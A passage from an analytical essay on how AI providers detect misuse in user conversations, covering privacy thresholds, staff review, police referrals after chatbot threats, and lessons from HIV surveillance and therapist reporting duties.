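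| Minimum group size | First week in which the group would appear | Conversations in the scheme by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6,300 |
| 50 | 9 | 51,100 |
| 200 | 11 | 204,700 |

Raising the minimum from 50 to 200 would make the published data safer, but it would add two weeks to the detection lag and let the scheme grow to four times the size before it was detected. A scheme that stayed small would never appear. If the provider examined every conversation, the group would appear within two weeks even with a minimum of 200. A provider can therefore keep a high minimum and still find new misuse early only if a model reads everyone's conversations.

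A minimum number of accounts is meant to ensure that a group contains many different people, but the tool can count only accounts. The rule can therefore hide a lone user who invents a dangerous new technique but not a fraudster with 200 accounts. It is least likely to hide the coordinated networks that Insights has been good at finding.

### Separate rules for safety staff and for publication

Anthropic gets around the conflict by applying minimum group sizes only where they protect somebody from outsiders. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that employees can't read raw conversations in research runs. The safety version has no minimum group sizes, and a few authorized staff can trace its results to accounts. It also drops the auditor, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

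This makes sense, because the main danger in publishing a small group is that a reader may recognize somebody in it, and the safety version has very few readers. An attacker like the one in *CLIOPATRA* would learn nothing without seeing its output. But this approach replaces a technical protection with trust in Anthropic's staff and its access controls. The privacy threat model Anthropic gave the Imperial testers specifically excludes internal use of Insights, so their audit provides no evidence about how well those controls work.

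The two versions aren't completely separate either, because Anthropic tells its safety team about misuse that research runs happen to reveal. Higher minimums in future studies will make these discoveries rarer, so the team will have to rely more on its own searches.

A provider could also review small groups of conversations in stages. Safety staff would first see only a description of each group, with private details removed, and would have to state a reason before reading the conversations. Suppose a search produces 1,000 groups of five conversations, and 20 of the descriptions look suspicious. Staff would read 100 conversations instead of 5,000. They would still need to check a few harmless-looking groups at random.

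The provider could let an outside auditor inspect the record of which groups staff had opened and why. It could also publish the share of opened groups that contained misuse, which would reveal nothing about any user. If that share were close to zero, staff would be reading a lot of innocent people's conversations for little benefit. Differential privacy would be much more useful for a few published totals of this kind than for thousands of written descriptions, because a little noise hardly changes a large count.

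### Anonymous HIV testing of newborns

Public health agencies have tried the more drastic solution of destroying the link to the individual before looking at the data. In November 1987, New York State began testing newborns' blood for HIV antibodies without recording whose blood it was. Hospitals were already drawing blood from every baby's heel to check for inherited disorders. *Passing the Test* (Abramson, 1999), a history of the program, describes how the state removed the identifying details from the samples and kept only a few facts, such as the mother's age and zip code and the baby's race. Massachusetts had started a similar program a year earlier.

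A newborn's antibodies come from the mother, so the survey measured how many women giving birth had HIV. Officials didn't ask for consent, because women who refused might have differed from those who agreed, making the results misleading. The survey found that in some neighborhoods as many as 4% of the women had HIV, which led to new prevention and education programs there.

Anonymity also meant that nobody could tell a mother that her baby's sample had tested positive. In 1987 this seemed acceptable, since doctors had no reliable treatment to offer. By 1995 the survey had spread to 45 states and tested more than 12.5 million samples. By then a trial had also shown that the drug AZT, given to the mother before and during birth and then to the baby, greatly reduced the baby's risk of infection. The National Academies record that these results led to federal guidelines in July 1995 calling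 for counseling and voluntary testing for all pregnant women.

The federal government suspended the survey that spring under pressure from politicians who wanted to inform the mothers. Representative Gary Ackerman had introduced a bill to require this, and a California state senator compared the survey to the Alabama study in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A May 1995 Los Angeles Times editorial, *How Politics Undermines Good Science*, objected that the survey could hardly have helped the babies. Its results arrived long after birth, but treatment had to start before birth, and about three-quarters of the babies who tested positive weren't infected. The editorial favored more testing of pregnant women instead.

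Despite these arguments, in February 1997 New York replaced the anonymous survey with a program that tested every newborn by name and informed the mother. Abramson attributes the change mainly to politics, and notes that legislators first proposed it in 1993, before there was much evidence that it would prevent infections. The state had deliberately avoided learning which babies were in danger. The bill's supporters could still unfairly accuse it of knowing and keeping it secret, and that accusation was much easier to explain than the statistical case for anonymity.

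An AI provider that permanently unlinked its data could face the same accusation. If it announced that 300 conversations in its sample came from people being blackmailed, few people would be satisfied to hear that it couldn't find them. Unlinking is also better suited to counting a known problem than to recognizing a new one. The newborn survey worked because a laboratory test for HIV already existed. In 1981, when there was no test, doctors recognized AIDS by examining and questioning particular patients, which is impossible with an anonymous blood sample.

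## When should a search lead to a named user, or to the police?

AI providers generally let a few safety staff look up individual accounts when a pattern suggests that users are breaking the rules. Providers contact the police only when they see a serious danger to somebody. The referrals that have drawn the most attention concern people who threatened violence, which is not a new kind of misuse and which providers already have detectors for. These cases still show how hard it is to set a threshold, even when the harm is easy to define.

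### From a pattern to an account

Anthropic's safety staff can trace an Insights group to the accounts behind it if the group's title describes something the rules prohibit, such as inciting hatred. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic strictly limits this review to staff who need it for safety work and keeps as little data as the tool requires.

These grounds suit known misuse better than new misuse. A group of conversations can look strange without matching any rule, so the reviewer has no violation to cite as a reason for opening it. Staff could then read a handful of the conversations without the users' names before anyone looks up the accounts.

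OpenAI has described a process that starts from individual conversations. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the steps are roughly these:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, along with relevant past behavior, and decides whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult ones.
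4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Unlike a ban, a referral to the police gives the user no chance to appeal before officers arrive. OpenAI handles suicidal users differently, directing them to crisis services and, in rare cases, alerting a teenager's parents.

Anthropic's published terms leave more room for judgment. The company generally gives user data to governments only when legal process requires it, with an exception for emergencies involving imminent death or physical harm. But its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows disclosure that Anthropic believes in good faith is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. A large fraud could meet that standard without coming close to qualifying for the emergency exception. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic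 Can* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that the policies explain what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how quickly or against what threshold.

How long a provider keeps its records also limits which accounts it can trace. Under its 2025 privacy documentation, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Unflagged conversations could be deleted much sooner, depending on the user's settings. This is reasonable for privacy, but it makes known misuse easier to trace than new misuse, because conversations from a new scheme are mostly unflagged.

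Business customers with zero-data-retention agreements are largely exempt from later review, because the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Under OpenAI's new system for these customers, they decide whether to share anything beyond a basic alert. Even without such an agreement, a company that builds an app on a model usually doesn't tell the provider who its users are, so the provider can trace a conversation to the company, but only the company can identify the user.

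### Four threats of violence

On September 26, 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and a human team reviewed them because of their severity, then reported them to law enforcement. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home and that court records list a felony charge filed on September 30. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation (*Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*, Tech Times UK, 2026), so this account relies on the investigators.

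OpenAI has faced the opposite complaint, that it failed to report a user to the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it, but hadn't told the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

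Accounts differ on why OpenAI did not alert the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that plaintiffs accuse the company's global affairs team of blocking recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the province sued in September 2026, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Altman has apologized for the failure to alert law enforcement.

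Two other cases fall between these extremes. In Palm Beach County, Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which gave two months of his messages to the sheriff's office. In San Francisco, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking.

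| Place | What the provider did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and contacted police only after the attack | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
| Palm Beach County | OpenAI told the FBI | Arrest in May 2026, guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| San Francisco | Anthropic banned the account and told police the following Tuesday about messages from a Friday in August 2026 | No arrest or charge as of September 4 |
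| Bonita Springs | Anthropic told law enforcement | Arrest and a felony charge by September 30, 2026 |

### What the cases show about thresholds

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's system had already found the attacker's account. The first failure came in deciding whether to refer it to the police, which a more sensitive search wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI also failed to detect a second account that the attacker had opened. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

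The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who foresaw it in June 2025 might have said it wasn't imminent. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the same account today. But it still describes its test as "imminent and credible", and users can't tell from those words alone where the line is. Any test loose enough to flag an attack eight months away will also flag many people who never act on what they write.

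A conversation rarely contains the evidence needed to tell these people apart. In the Palm Beach County case, the former girlfriend had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages. Detectives compared the chat logs with the texts the user had sent her, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about the case. OpenAI had only what he had written in the chats. The police could check whether a real woman was in danger, which is a good reason to refer a case before the provider is certain. But a visit from armed officers burdens the user much more than a refused request does.

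Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often referrals are right. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Regular reports should begin in early 2027. To be useful, they would need to include how many cases staff reviewed and referred, and what the police found.

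Even arrests would be a poor measure of how accurate reports to the police are. The Florida law in the Bonita Springs case covers written threats of a mass shooting, so a conviction wouldn't show that the woman would have attacked anyone. The public also hears about attackers whom a provider failed to report and people the police arrest, but seldom about people whom officers visit and find harmless.

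Speed is a separate problem. Anthropic took from Friday afternoon until Tuesday morning to contact the San Francisco police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with disturbing content. Looser criteria would add to their work, and because violent attacks are rare, most of the extra cases would be false alarms.

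These thresholds work poorly for new kinds of misuse. The first few conversations in a new scheme may not involve a potential victim or break any law, whereas a threat to shoot someone has a potential victim and is often illegal. A provider that finds an odd network of dating personas might close accounts, warn other companies or preserve the records while it investigates. It would have a case for going straight to the police only if the conversations also pointed to a grave danger, such as someone trying to make a virus more contagious.

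### What happened when states reported HIV by name

For many infectious diseases, doctors in the United States report patients to health departments by name. The departments need names to remove duplicate reports, contact people the patient may have infected and offer treatment. Doctors reported AIDS cases this way from early in the epidemic. After a test for HIV became available in 1985, states also had to decide whether to collect the names of people who were infected but not yet ill.

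Colorado began requiring reports of HIV infection by name in 1985. Many gay men and civil liberties advocates objected that people could lose their jobs or insurance if the list leaked, and that fear of being listed would keep people from getting tested. Maryland and Texas tried using codes instead of names, but many reports had incomplete codes, and Texas later switched to names. CDC recommended named reporting for every state in 2005, and all had adopted it by 2008.

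The feared collapse in HIV testing didn't happen. *Effect of HIV Reporting by Name on Use of HIV Testing in Publicly Funded Counseling and Testing Programs* (Nakashima, Horsley and colleagues, 1998) compared testing in the year before and the year after six states introduced named reporting. Testing rose in four states, by 16% to 63%. It fell in Louisiana and Michigan, but by about as much as expected from earlier trends.

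These totals could hide a deterrent effect on the people most at risk. Testing of people who injected drugs fell in three of the six states, and testing of gay men fell in two. Many people also didn't know the rules, and a policy can't deter someone who has never heard of it. Hecht, Chesney and colleagues (2000), in *Does HIV reporting by name deter testing?*, surveyed people at high risk in several states and found that fewer than a quarter could correctly identify their own state's policy.

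People seem more willing to be tested for HIV when they know they can do it anonymously. In *Trial of anonymous versus confidential human immunodeficiency virus testing*, Fehrs, Fleming and colleagues (1988) reported that demand rose by about 50% overall and 125% among gay and bisexual men after Oregon clinics began offering anonymous tests. Growing publicity about AIDS may explain part of the rise. CDC later encouraged states to keep anonymous testing available alongside named reporting, so the most worried people could still be tested without giving their names.

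The *WHO guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance* (2017) accept that agencies sometimes need names. They also say that people have an obligation to contribute when complete data are necessary and protections are in place, and that agencies then don't need informed consent. In return, agencies may collect data only for a legitimate public health purpose, and they must keep identifiable data secure and look for possible harms before they begin.

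The most relevant of the 17 guidelines, the last, is against sharing identifiable surveillance data with agencies that are likely to use them against individuals or for purposes unrelated to public health. Doctors report HIV cases to people whose job is to treat patients and trace their contacts, whereas an AI provider's referral often goes straight to the police. By analogy, a provider that searches everyone's conversations to understand new misuse shouldn't treat the results as a general source of police leads. The analogy is weaker for an explicit threat to kill, since even therapists in many states may or must break confidentiality over one.

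### What the law requires and limits

The laws written for advanced AI mostly require companies to report incidents rather than users. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. An incident is serious only if it has led to harm such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure, so a threat in a chat doesn't qualify.

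California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. But a catastrophic risk under this law generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so one user with a rifle falls outside the definition.

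The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. This duty applies less clearly to private conversations with a chatbot than to posts on a social network.

US law generally allows a provider to report a threat but doesn't require it. The Stored Communications Act lets companies disclose messages if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law also allows such disclosure but rarely compels it, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Child sexual abuse material is an exception in the United States. Providers must report it once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026.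 The number is so large partly because the law specifies what to report and where to send it.

Governments also sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for data in the same six months. In the previous six months, they sent ten, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 200 referrals, but they suggest that OpenAI now starts many more of these emergency contacts than the police do.

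Data protection law limits the search itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider needs a legal basis for reading conversations, must collect and keep no more than its purpose requires, and has to take special care with sensitive subjects such as health. The regulation also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which is one reason to have staff review bans. Its preamble recognizes that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases, but this gives much less support for reporting everyone in a suspicious group.

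### Should providers refer more users?

British Columbia's government argues that a warning from OpenAI could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, and wants a court to order the company to change how it handles dangerous conversations. Some OpenAI staff reportedly wanted to alert the police in 2025. Van Dort favors a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that companies don't each set their own threshold. In December 2026 a coalition of US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about the use of chatbots to plan gun violence and asked for stronger safeguards in general, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

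The best argument for referring more users to the police is that a provider may have the only early warning of an attack. Police can combine that warning with facts the provider lacks, such as a previous complaint or a gun purchase. A mistaken police visit does harm, but far less than a school shooting.

OpenAI's policy staff defended the higher threshold in 2025 partly on privacy grounds. According to AI CERTs, which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal, several reviewers also worried that wrongful referrals would discourage vulnerable people from seeking help. With wider referral, someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop talking, and the chance to calm them could be lost. It could also become impossible to detect someone determined to attack, since they can move to a model on their own computer.

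Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they think someone is watching. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Readers of those articles had done nothing illegal. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

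A laboratory experiment is closer to the situation of a chatbot user. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 people talked about themselves to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Some believed that software ran the interviewer, and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. Users who learn that staff may read their conversations could become more guarded, like the people who believed a person was in control, though the experiment involved no threat of arrest.

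The most worrying evidence about reporting rules comes from psychotherapy. After a 1976 California ruling known as Tarasoff, many states required therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient had threatened. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared states that adopted mandatory duties at different times and estimated that these laws raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because dangerous patients avoided therapy or hid their intentions. This is a single observational study, and other changes in those states could have affected the result, so it can't establish that reporting rules cause deaths. It does show why an evaluation of referrals should consider whether they lead dangerous people to avoid help or hide their plans, as well as how many attackers they stop.

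The HIV studies are more reassuring, but patients had a strong reason to get tested and could often do so anonymously. Many also didn't know about the reporting rules. Chatbot users may learn from news of arrests that their chats can be reported. The Florida sheriff used the Bonita Springs case to warn people that they are "never truly anonymous".

A provider could measure how a widely reported arrest affects its own users. It could count conversations about violent thoughts, depression and other sensitive subjects before and after the arrest, and compare any change with the change in conversations about cooking or homework. Staff would need only the totals, so they wouldn't have to read anyone's messages. A drop would be hard to interpret, because would-be attackers and people seeking help might both have left. Anonymous surveys of users could help separate the two, although would-be attackers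 are unlikely to answer honestly.
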